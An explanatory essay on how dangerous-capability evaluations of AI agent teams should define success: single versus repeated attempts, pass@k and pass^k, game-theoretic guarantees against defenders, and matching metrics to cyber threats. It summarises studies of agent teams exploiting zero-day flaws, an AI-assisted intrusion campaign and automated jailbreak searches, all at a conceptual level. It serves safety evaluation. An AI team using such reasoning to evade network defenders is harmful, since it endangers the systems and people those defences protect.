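# Guaranteed, expected or occasional success: defining and testing dangerous capabilities of AI agent teams

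## Three meanings of "the team can do it"

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network. AI companies use these tests to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. The system may be a single agent, meaning a language model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal, or a team of agents that split the work.

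Developers judge the results against dangerous-capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, defines these as points where specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". They are the most common kind of threshold in company frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), although a capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind makes a threshold testable. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the harm, then map the threshold to a score on those tasks.

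AI systems can behave differently from one run to the next, so a team may reach the goal once and then fail on the next try. "The team can do it" could therefore mean that it succeeds every time, at some average rate, or occasionally.

### The 3-of-10 record

In an invented example, an evaluator puts four AI agents into a copy of a company's network and gives them the goal of getting a protected file out past an automated defender. A team here means two or more agents working toward one goal, whether or not they can communicate. A run is one complete attempt by the whole team, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure. The evaluator restores the network after each run. The team gets the file out in three of ten runs.

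If "can" means every time, this team can't, because it failed seven of its ten runs. If it means on average, the team's success rate is 30%, but ten runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. If one success in ten runs is enough, the team can do it, since it succeeded three times.

The first of those verdicts needs some care. Guaranteed success means that the team has a joint plan that succeeds whatever the opponent and the environment do. Seven failures show that the team didn't follow such a plan. They don't show that no such plan exists, since the agents may have missed it. Ten successes wouldn't have settled the matter either. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, an unbroken run of successes does not establish that the true probability is exactly one, and the next defender might do something that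 the first ten did not. (A softer standard is the guaranteed probability, the highest chance of success that the team can secure against every opponent.)

Published thresholds mostly don't specify which meaning they use. The cyber threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is an average. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists reliability, speed, scale and concealment among the factors that make a capability significantly dangerous. Neither document attaches a success rate to expected harm or reliability.

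### From runs to attempts

The ten runs matter because of what they imply outside the test. An attempt is one complete try at the harmful goal in the real world. K is the number of attempts available, and all K attempts together make up a campaign. Write p for the per-run success probability, the chance that one run succeeds under stated conditions. If the attempts are independent of each other and each has the same p, the arithmetic is short:

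| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value at p = 0.3, K = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-of-K success | Every attempt succeeds | p^K | about 0.000006 |
| Expected success rate | Average share of attempts that succeed | p | 0.3 |
| Any-of-K success | At least one attempt succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^K | about 0.97 |

The top row is the probability that all ten attempts succeed, 0.3^10. The bottom row is the probability that at least one succeeds, which is one minus the probability that all ten fail, or 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97. So at a fixed skill level, the team is more than 160,000 times more likely to succeed at least once than to succeed every time.

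All-of-K success is the closest that counting successes can get to a guarantee, but it does not establish one. A team with p = 0.99 succeeds in all ten attempts in about 90% of campaigns, even though it has no plan that always works. The 0.97 probability of at least one success in ten attempts is also only as reliable as the estimate of p = 0.3 used to calculate it. If the true p is 7%, at the bottom of the interval, ten attempts yield at least one success only about half the time.

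Both assumptions can fail. A real attempt can change the conditions for later ones. A defender may close the hole after the first try, or the team may keep a password it stole during a failed one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) limits the usual estimates to trials in which earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. Testers can meet that condition by resetting everything between attempts, but nothing resets the environment between real attempts.

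The assumption of equal p is easier to overlook. Suppose the evaluator had got the same 3 of 10 record from ten different networks, three that the team always breaks into and seven that it never does. If someone then picks one of those networks at random and has the team attack it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 30%, while the formula gives 97%. The chance of ten successes is also 30%.

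Real data on single agents show a similar pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave language models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each task and a full reset between attempts. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts on average. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% of them all twenty times. If p were 0.517 for every task, the formulas would predict practically 100% and about two in a million. The observed figures differ because the tasks plainly vary in difficulty. Using an average over mixed conditions in the formulas overstates any-of-K success and understates all-of-K success, so p has to be reported with the conditions it applies to.

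### Where pass@k and pass^k came from

In the benchmark literature, any-of-K success is called pass@k and all-of-K success is called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). Both metrics were designed to measure useful work by single agents or models, not harm.

The idea behind pass@k is the older of the two. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turns line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs, and they counted a task as solved if the system produced an acceptable program within a fixed number of trials. With 100 trials it solved 44.7% of the tasks, up from about a quarter when it used only its top-ranked translation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. On 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2%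 with 100. Pass@k suits this work because automatic tests can find the one correct program among a hundred. Someone with a harmful goal can often check for success just as easily, for example by seeing whether a file has left the network.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how to estimate pass@k from a limited record. Given n runs with c successes, take every possible set of k runs and find the share that contains at least one success:

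pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The 3-of-10 record contains 120 different sets of three runs. Of these, 35 consist entirely of failures, so the estimate for three attempts is 85/120, or 0.71. Plugging the observed 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^3 gives 0.66. The paper warns that this shortcut is biased, and for k above 1 the bias runs downward on average, which is the wrong direction for anyone worried about a single success. The better estimator has limits too. At k = 10 it returns exactly 1 for this record, because there is only one set of ten runs and it contains successes.

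In the Codex work, the best temperature (which controls how random the output is) for one of the smaller models was 0.2 when only one sample counted and 0.8 when one success in 100 samples was enough. More varied samples include more bad attempts but also give a better chance that at least one succeeds. A success rate measured with settings chosen for reliability may therefore understate what an agent team could achieve for someone who needs it to work only once.

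Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which tests agents that handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers. Customer service agents need to handle the same request correctly every time, so pass^k measures the chance that all k trials of a task succeed. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its chance of completing a task in all eight trials was only about 25%. They contrasted this reliability with the "discovery" that pass@k measures. At k = 1, both measures equal the average success rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise recommends pass@k when one good result is enough and pass^k when users need the agent to work every time.

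*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on a model's capabilities. That is right for someone deciding whether to buy the system, but pass^k is the most reassuring measure available to someone deciding whether the system is dangerous. The 3-of-10 team would score 0.000006 on it.

### Whose worst case?

"Worst case" causes a similar confusion, because people use it for two quite different standards.

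In game theory and much of computer security, the worst case is the strongest defence anyone could mount, and a team meets this standard if it succeeds against that defence. This is hard to do, so few teams will count as dangerous if an evaluator requires it.

In AI safety policy, the phrase is more often about the team. The evaluator assumes that someone else will get more out of the agents than the evaluator did, with better tools, better instructions or more computing power. Google writes that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk, so evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tests of safeguards, and give the testers extra advantages to make up for a real attacker's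 greater effort.

The two standards have opposite effects on the result. A better defender in the invented network might lower the agents' record from 3 of 10 to none, while better tools for the agents might raise it to 6. Both evaluators could truthfully say that they had tested the worst case, so the phrase is of little use until they specify whether they mean the worst case for the agents or for the defender.

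### What a team adds

The formulas don't depend on how many agents took part, but what determines p changes with a team. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare a team of language models to a network of computers. As in such a network, the agents act at the same time, each with a partial view, and share what they know only by sending messages. Any agent can make an error that spreads to the rest.

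The need to coordinate is the most visible drawback of using a team. When Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks, extra agents sped up the work mainly when the subtasks were independent, with almost no gain when most subtasks depended on earlier ones. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that teams even performed worse than a single-agent baseline in its test world, and attributed the drop to the separate difficulty of coordinating. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when the agents knew which of them was the expert. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

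Agents also tend to fail together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that agents built from the same model and instructions often share systematic errors, which can cancel the benefit of adding more agents. Mixing models only partly avoids this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated across models, and more strongly among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

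Suppose each of four agents misjudges a critical step 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four get it wrong once in 10,000 runs. In the simple model from *Phase Transition*, the agents are all right or all wrong together with some probability and act independently otherwise. If that probability is one half, all four get it wrong about 5% of the time, and checking each other's work loses most of its value. But if the plan needs every agent to get its own step right, the same correlation raises the team's chance of success from about 66% to 78%. An evaluator therefore can't work out a team's p from tests of its members one by one and has to run the whole team.

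The remaining difficulty is imperfect information, which means that each agent sees only part of the situation and may not know what its teammates or opponents know. Poker players, for example, have to act without seeing each other's cards. *TeamGym* (2026) gives the same decision problem to one agent that has all the key facts and to a team whose members each have some of them. The difference in results measures how much performance is lost by having to communicate. Another version places each member's facts in longer documents, to separate the difficulty of finding information from the difficulty of sharing it.

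In the invented network, one agent might watch the file server while another watches the defender's alarm. If the alarm goes off and the warning message arrives late, the first agent can't tell whether there has been an alarm. It has to choose the same action either way, even though copying the file is right in one case and ruinous in the other.

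## What a team can guarantee against an opponent

A team does worse when one of its agents can't tell whether the alarm has gone off, and a smaller game shows how much worse it can do. Two agents face two doors, left and right. At the same moment, each agent picks a door to go through and a guard picks one to watch. The team succeeds if both agents go through the same door and the guard is watching the other. The guard may know the team's plan in advance but can't predict a coin toss.

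No fixed plan always works. If the agents agree to go left, a guard who knows this will watch the left door, and likewise for the right. Sending them through different doors never succeeds. By the strictest definition, this team isn't capable of getting in, although it may well succeed on any given night.

### Forcing an outcome

Logicians have given that strictest definition an exact form. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, took it from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. There, a group is "alpha-effective" for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the outcome falls in that set. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, developed the idea into what is now coalition logic. Group C can bring about a result φ if

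there is a joint action by C such that, for every action by everyone else, φ holds afterwards.

The group must choose its joint action first, and that one action must work against anything the others might do, including the reply they would choose if they knew that action in advance.

Coalition logic deals with one simultaneous move at a time. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman extended the definition to games with many steps in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. Each member of the group follows a strategy, a rule that determines its next move from the history so far. The group can guarantee a goal if some combination of its members' strategies reaches it whatever the others do.

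They contrast this with a weaker claim, using the example of a computer whose processors share memory. A processor has the "collaborative possibility" of reading a memory cell if it can do so when the other processors cooperate, and the "adversarial possibility" if it has a strategy to read the cell whatever the others do. Successful test runs, like the three in the 3-of-10 record, prove only collaborative possibility.

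Alur and colleagues point out that a guarantee still holds when a component becomes part of a larger system, because the definition already allowed for anything the rest of the system could do. A team whose plan beats every move available to the test defender would therefore also beat a new defender with the same moves, but a collaborative possibility may disappear when conditions change.

Showing that a team can't guarantee a result doesn't show that its opponents can prevent it. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes the two. A team can't guarantee a result if its opponents have a counter-action to each of its joint actions, even if they need a different one each time. To be able to prevent the result, the opponents need a single counter-action that works against every joint action. In the two-door game, each fixed plan fails against some guard position, but each guard position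 also lets some fixed plan through, so neither side can guarantee anything. Showing that a network is safe therefore requires proving that the defender can guarantee stopping the team.

Wang also shows that if a group of agents can't force a result, no smaller group within it can either. A larger group might still be able to, for example when a third agent joins two who can't force the result themselves.

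### Acting on a partial view

These definitions assume that every player knows the full state of the game. With imperfect information, an agent that can't see the guard has to act the same way wherever the guard stands, so it can't follow a plan such as "take whichever door is free".

That restriction doesn't settle who has to know that the plan works. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) compares three answers. Suppose the guard has settled at the left door and won't move, but neither agent can see this. The team has objective ability, because "both go right" would work from the actual situation, even though the agents have no reason to prefer it to "both go left". Subjective ability requires one joint plan that works in every situation that any member considers possible. The team lacks this, because for all the agents know,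 the guard is at the right door. Common-knowledge ability requires the plan to work also in the situations that one agent thinks another might consider possible, and so on without end.

Subjective ability can still fall short, as their meeting example shows. It is 3pm in Greenwich. Agent 1 doesn't know whether she is in Paris or London, and can go to the meeting now or wait an hour. Agent 2 doesn't know whether it is winter or summer in London, and can go at 3pm or 4pm local time. The agents are in fact in Paris in winter, where it is 4pm, so they meet if agent 1 goes now and agent 2 goes at 4pm.

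But agent 1 thinks they might be in London in winter, where going now works only if agent 2 goes at 3pm. If they were, agent 2 couldn't rule out London in summer, when the local time is already 4pm and going at 3pm fails. Each agent knows a joint plan that works in every situation it considers possible. But no single plan works in all three situations, so neither agent can rely on the other to follow the same plan.

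Objective ability is useful in a danger assessment, even though it may look too generous, because it describes a team that needs only a tip to succeed. An insider who knows where the guard stands can provide that tip in one line of instructions. If an evaluator gives the agents no such help, the test measures only what they can do without an insider.

Agents can also inform each other. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) uses a shell game in which a shuffler puts a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where the ball goes but can't choose a shell, and the other can choose but can't see. Under most earlier definitions, which require every member to know that the plan works, the pair can't win. The paper's definition lets members pool their knowledge before acting, so the pair can win.

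The earlier definitions also imply, oddly, that a guesser who sees the ball and makes the choice can win alone but loses that ability as soon as she teams up with someone who can't see. Pooling removes this oddity by treating communication as effortless and perfect. A team whose messages arrive late or not at all falls somewhere between the two definitions, and a yes-or-no answer can't show where.

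### What coins and messages are worth

The guaranteed probability can. An opponent policy is the rule by which defenders act and respond during a run. For each plan the team could follow, find the opponent policy that gives it the lowest chance of success. The guaranteed probability is the highest of these lowest chances:

guaranteed probability = max over team plans of (min over opponent policies of P(success))

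Suppose the agents in the two-door game choose at random, each with a private coin. Agent 1 goes left with probability a and agent 2 goes left with probability b. If the guard watches the right door, the team succeeds with probability ab. If the guard watches the left door, it succeeds with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). With fair coins both probabilities are 1/4, so the team secures 1/4 wherever the guard stands. The team can't guarantee more, because the product of the two probabilities, a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), is never more than 1/16, so they can't both exceed 1/4.

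A shared coin removes the risk that the agents pick different doors. Both go left on heads and right on tails, and the guard, who can't see the coin, stops them half the time. No team can do better without seeing the guard, because a guard who also tosses a coin stops every plan at least half the time.

The agents can make the same random choices without communicating during the run if someone copies the same list of random doors into their instructions beforehand. Two copies of one model might match even without a list, if they respond alike to the same instructions, but a guard with access to that model could then predict the door. Calling a team "non-communicating" therefore isn't precise enough, because the team can guarantee a 1/2 chance of success if its members start with a common secret, but only 1/4 if they don't.

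If one agent is a scout who sees the guard before choosing but can't signal, the scout takes the free door and the other agent tosses a coin, so they match half the time. Adding a shared coin doesn't help, because it contains no information about the guard. A single left-or-right message from the scout raises the probability of a match to 1. If one message in ten is lost at random and the other agent then guesses, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

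| What the agents have | Best plan | Guaranteed probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No randomness, no view of the guard | None works | 0 |
| A private coin each | Each follows its own coin | 1/4 |
| A shared coin that the guard can't see | Both follow the coin | 1/2 |
| A scout who can't signal | Scout takes the free door, partner guesses | 1/2 |
| A scout who can signal | Both take the free door | 1 |

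The agents' individual skill is the same in every row. The rows differ in what the agents can see, share and randomise, so an evaluator who changes the team's message channel is testing a different team.

The row with private coins is an example of what Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller called a team-maxmin equilibrium in the 1990s. Their theory applies to teammates who share a goal, face one opponent and can't coordinate their random choices. The team picks the independent random choices that make its worst case as good as possible. In the two-door game, each agent tosses a fair coin, and if the guard does too, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

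Two agents with private coins do worse if they have to commit to their odds before the guard does. A single player facing one opponent in a game like this loses nothing by revealing its odds first, as von Neumann's minimax theorem implies. If the two agents commit first, they can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of success. If the guard commits first, even to a fair coin, they can agree in advance on the left door and succeed half the time. The same team can therefore look twice as capable when it has studied a fixed defender as when the defender has studied it.

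If the team with private coins gets ten tries and the guard can move between them, each try succeeds with probability 1/4 whatever happened before, because the new tosses don't depend on the old ones. By the any-of-K formula, the team's chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. Its chance of getting in all ten times is about one in a million. A team that learned the guard's habits between tries could do better than 94%. But if the first failure ends the game, the team's chance of getting in at least once stays at 25%.

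### Sure, almost sure and as sure as you like

With no limit on the number of tries, the chance of getting in at least once approaches 1, although an endless run of bad coin flips remains logically possible. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) distinguishes such cases in games where one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it, with both moving at the same time.

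In one of their games, the first player throws snowballs at one of two windows, and the second has to stand behind one of them. The second player can dodge any fixed sequence of throws forever with the right sequence of positions. If the first player chooses the window by coin toss before each throw, they hit half the time, and so eventually hit with probability 1. They call this almost-sure winning. Sure winning is stricter and requires the player to reach the target in every possible course of events. In the repeated two-door game with private coins, the team's win is also almost sure but not sure, and takes four tries on average.

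Limit-sure winning is weaker, because the player can get its probability of winning as close to 1 as it likes, but not to 1. In the example, a player hides behind a small hill while an opponent holds a single snowball. Running home works unless the opponent throws at that moment, and a throw at any other time wastes the snowball. If the player runs with probability 1% in each round, the opponent's throw has at most a 1% chance of hitting, so the player gets home with probability at least 99%. Running with probability 0.1% instead raises this to 99.9%, but against an opponent who keeps waiting, the player hides for about 1,000 rounds on average rather than 100.

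De Alfaro and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. A player with a sure win can finish within a fixed number of rounds, and one with an almost-sure win can keep the average number of rounds finite. When the win is only limit-sure, the average has no upper bound as the probability of winning approaches 1.

A time limit in an evaluation therefore prevents a patient team from using its best plan. If the snowball game stops after 20 rounds, the player does best by picking one of the 20 at random to run in, which guarantees a 95% chance of success. With five rounds, the guarantee falls to 80%. A defender in the real world, by contrast, might have to stay alert for months.

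### Attaching a number to the guarantee

In logics that allow probabilities, "the group can bring about φ" becomes "the group can bring about φ with probability at least d". The meaning of d depends on which opponents the guarantee covers.

Bulling and Jamroga's *What Agents Can Probably Enforce* measures what a group can achieve against a predicted opponent rather than the worst possible one. In their example, an agent cannot force either of two outcomes, because the other player has a counter to each of its moves. But past behaviour suggests that the other player picks one particular move seven times out of ten, so the agent can bring about whichever outcome it prefers with probability 0.7.

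Suppose the guard has likewise watched the left door on 70% of past nights. If both agents go right, they succeed 70% of the time against a guard who keeps to that pattern, but never against one who has learned their plan. The 70% is an expected success rate under stated conditions, not a guaranteed probability, although the phrase "with probability at least 0.7" could describe either.

*Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) keeps the worst-case opponent and adds chance and imperfect information. A group can enforce a goal with probability at least d if it has a joint strategy that achieves the goal with at least that probability, whatever strategy the others use. Each member must act the same way in situations it can't tell apart. This is the formal counterpart of the guaranteed probability.

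*Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games* (Naumov and Ros, 2019) gives an example of how much a partner can add. One self-driving car is overtaking another when a truck appears ahead. If the overtaking car accelerates, it passes safely with probability 0.9 if the other car slows down, 0.6 if it holds its speed and 0 if it accelerates. Alone, the overtaking car can guarantee nothing. Together, the two cars can guarantee a safe pass with probability 0.9, or give up on passing and avoid a collision with certainty. Someone who tested only the overtaking car, with an uncooperative partner, would therefore report a zero probability of passing safely.

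### What a computer can check

If the agents see everything, checking a guarantee is fairly easy. Alur and colleagues give a method for alternating-time temporal logic whose running time is proportional to the size of the game times the length of the claim. For games with simultaneous moves, de Alfaro and colleagues find the positions of sure winning in linear time, and those of almost-sure and limit-sure winning in quadratic time. But the games can be very large, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the description. A network of 30 machines, each either compromised or not, has about a billion states.

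Software exists for the probabilistic case too. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker and tries it on examples including robot navigation and gene regulation. The checker requires full information, and some of its claims need careful reading. One is that the group can reach a target while keeping at least a 0.8 chance of moving in the right direction at each step. If any wrong step ends the attempt, ten steps at 0.8 each will all succeed only about 11% of the time.

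Imperfect information makes the problem far harder. For a single agent, Alur and colleagues show that checking a guarantee takes exponential time in the worst case. For two or more cooperating agents that remember what they have seen, they show that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every game. Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues show how to turn any computer program into a game in which two agents have a strategy for avoiding an error exactly when the program eventually halts. A general method for checking team guarantees would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

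This result does not apply to every kind of team. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that checking is possible if the agents form a hierarchy, with each seeing at least as much as those below it. The scout and partner form such a hierarchy, but the agents in the invented network do not, because the one watching the file server and the one watching the alarm each see something the other misses. Earlier work had shown that checking is also possible for agents that share all their observations and for agents with limited or no memory. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in theory their teams belong with the limited-memory cases, but they have far too many possible memory states for checking to be practical.

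A fixed limit on the length of a run also makes the problem finite, but it can still be very large. Suppose an agent gets one of two signals at each of five steps and then chooses between two actions. A plan specifies an action for each of the 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible signal histories, so there are 2^62 possible plans. Two such agents have about 2 × 10^37 joint plans.

When a game combines chance with imperfect information, checking is undecidable even for one agent with memory. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues show, as their main result, that checking is no harder than in the version without chance if the group's members have no memory and don't randomise, though it is still at least as hard as the classic NP problems. But the team in the two-door game benefits from randomising. Without coins its guaranteed chance of success is 0, so a checker would correctly report that no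 plan of this kind has any guaranteed chance, and someone might take this to mean that the team is harmless. A modeller can fix this by making the coins part of the environment and having them land after the guard has taken up position. The timing matters because the opponent in this method sees the whole state of the game, which also makes it stronger than most real defenders.

All of these methods need a complete finite model of the game, which an evaluator rarely has for a company's network. They also calculate what the best plan would achieve, but a team of language models may never find that plan. Checking is therefore most useful for small models of a single step, for example to calculate how much a message channel helps the team, and evaluators have to use test runs for the rest.

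### Is a guarantee too much to ask?

Hardly any real system could literally guarantee success. Bulling and Jamroga criticise alternating-time temporal logic for its "all-or-nothing" view of success, though they accept it for life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions. This standard suits AI agents especially badly because language models usually pick their words partly at random, tools time out and messages get lost. If the scout's messages fail once in a million tries, the team is no longer guaranteed to win, so a danger threshold that required guaranteed success would not count the team as dangerous.

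Using the guaranteed probability avoids this problem. The opponent still chooses the most damaging policy, but the team no longer has to succeed every time. The team with the slightly unreliable messages scores 0.9999995 and the team with private coins scores 0.25, although both fail the literal standard.

Bulling and Jamroga also doubt that other agents will behave in the most hostile way, since they may be friendly, indifferent or too weak to do much harm. This objection is harder to answer than their first. "Every opponent policy" can only mean every policy within some set of powers, and the evaluator has to choose that set. If there is a second guard, even the scout who can signal scores 0. If the defender can unplug the whole network without losing anything, every team scores 0 against every target. A guaranteed probability therefore means little until the evaluator has stated what the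 defender can see, what it can do and what it would lose by each response.

Even with those powers fixed, test runs can give too high a figure if they leave out the team's most effective opponent, or too low a figure if the team hasn't found its best plan. Suppose two agents with private coins each go left 80% of the time. They succeed in 64% of runs against a guard who always watches the right door, but in only 4% against one who always watches the left. An evaluator who tried only the first guard would report 64%, although the team's current plan guarantees only 4% and its best plan would guarantee 25%. Testing against more defenders, including live ones who adapt, would reveal the 4%, but the agents would need a better plan to reach 25%.

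## Choosing the definition that fits the threat

The two-door team with private coins needs to get in only once to copy a single document, so the relevant figure is its 94% chance of getting in at least once in ten nights. If it has to get in every night, its chance is one in a million.

An evaluator therefore has to describe the threat before choosing a definition. Five questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

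1. Does one success do the harm? If it does, every other attempt can fail. If the harm builds up over many successes, their number matters.
2. How many attempts are possible? The answer sets K, which may be anything from one to many thousands.
3. Does a failure alert the defenders or end the campaign? If so, the any-of-K formula overstates the danger, because the team may never get its later attempts.
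4. Must the team keep the harm up over time? If so, getting in is only the start, and the team has to succeed again every day or every hour.
5. Would the actor try at all without a high chance of success? Someone with a lot to lose may not act on a 5% chance, so a low success rate can offer some protection.

A later answer can change the conclusion drawn from an earlier one. For example, a team that needs only one success and has a thousand targets is less dangerous than those two facts suggest if the first alarm shuts it out of all of them.

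The answers also depend on who is using the agents. A criminal may have thousands of acceptable targets, while an intelligence agency may have only one. CSIS points out that the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on whether its user is a novice, an expert, an organisation or a state, and recommends separate tests for each type of user.

| Threat | Definition that fits | What the evaluator needs |
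| --- | --- | --- |
| Many interchangeable targets | Any-of-K success | p across the range of targets, and K |
| Steady criminal activity | Expected number of successes | Average p times the number of attempts |
| A single covert operation | Per-attempt success probability | p against an alert opponent |
| Sustained control of a system | All-of-K success or guaranteed probability | Chance of keeping control in each period, against defenders who respond |

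### One success among many targets

Any-of-K success suits attackers who don't mind which target they hit. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes one, a Russian-speaking actor with limited skills who was probably working alone or in a small group. With the help of commercial AI services, the actor got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. On meeting a well-defended target, the actor moved on to an easier one. A test against a single hardened network would have made this actor look harmless. (The 600 devices are not 600 separate successes, since some of them appeared to belong to the same organisation.)

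An early test of an agent team relied on the same reasoning. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built a team of GPT-4 agents with a planner, a manager and several specialists. They tested it on 14 real flaws in web software without telling the agents what the flaws were. The team's success rate was 18% per run, but 42% when one success in five runs was enough. Zhu and colleagues chose the 42% as their main result because an attacker needs to succeed only once to break into a system. If all 14 flaws had been equally hard to exploit, the any-of-K formula would have predicted 63%, so extra attempts helped less than the 18% average suggests.

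An attacker can sometimes reuse a single success. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's model Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own during testing. Anyone who finds such a flaw can try it on every system that runs the same software, so it hardly matters how many searches failed first.

The choice between average and any-of-K success can reverse the conclusion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures for an automated search for ways to get harmful responses out of a single model. Attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but in cyber, influence operations and several other domains, a persistent search could still find at least one working method in most scenarios.

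### Who sets K?

The best objection to any-of-K success is that it can make almost anything look capable. Brooker illustrates this with a twenty-sided die in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. The die has a 72% chance of showing a chosen number at least once in 25 rolls and a 99.4% chance in 100, but only a 5% chance on each roll. The same happens to any system with p above zero, because 1 − (1 − p)^K rises toward 1 as K grows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example, where the same attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt but about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. An evaluator could therefore get almost any result by choosing K.

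Evaluators should base K, the number of attempts, on the threat rather than on their own preference. Suppose an attempt takes two hours and a software update will close the hole in 30 days. One team working around the clock then has at most 360 attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the evaluation and reporting results for a sequence of such numbers, rather than picking a favourable one afterwards.

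Brooker's complaint also mainly concerns useful work, where an agent that fails nine times out of ten annoys people. He accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable checks and no humans in the loop. Breaking into a network isn't simple, but an attacker has no customers who would be annoyed by failed attempts.

The reply works only if someone can estimate K, which is hard. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each part of an attack. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each would try, than about the probability of success. Evaluators should therefore report any-of-K success for a range of plausible values of K.

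However, Brooker is right about very large K. With a million targets, a team that succeeds once in a million attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A team that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is practically certain of at least one and can expect about a thousand. Any-of-K success barely separates these teams, so the evaluator needs to count successes.

### Crime as a business

Average profit matters to criminals who depend on a steady income. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that large-scale attacks must be profitable on average, not just in particular cases. Knowing a dog's name might occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it earned. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance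 settings, but not when defending two billion internet users against financially motivated crime.

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the average p. Unlike the any-of-K formula, this formula still holds when targets differ in difficulty. If the team that always breaks into three of ten networks and never into the rest spreads 100 attempts evenly across them, it succeeds 30 times, which is 100 times the average p of 0.3.

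Murray and colleagues build this into a model of yearly damage with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the harm per success. To use invented figures, if 50 groups each made 40 attempts a year, succeeded 2% of the time and caused $500,000 of damage per success, they would do $20 million of damage a year. Doubling the number of attempts would add as much damage as doubling the probability of success. In the nine scenarios they modelled, AI affected all four factors and no single factor dominated, though they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. A test that measures only the probability of success would miss any increase in the other three factors.

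Profitability also depends on the cost of each attempt. If an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker breaks even at p = 5%. If AI agents cut the cost to $1, the break-even rate falls to 0.1%. Cheaper attempts may therefore make a previously unprofitable attack dangerous even if the agents' success rate stays the same.

An average is a poor guide to rare disasters, though. A 0.1% chance of $10 billion in damage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 million, but a government that can absorb a $10 million loss every year may be unable to absorb a $10 billion loss even once. If one success could be catastrophic, the evaluator should report the probability of at least one success alongside the average.

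### When a failure can end the campaign

A failed attempt can expose the team as well as waste the attacker's time and money, the only losses considered so far. Security specialists often say that an intruder needs only one way in. Bejtlich's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) adds that the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder, and that bigger incidents are more likely to attract attention.

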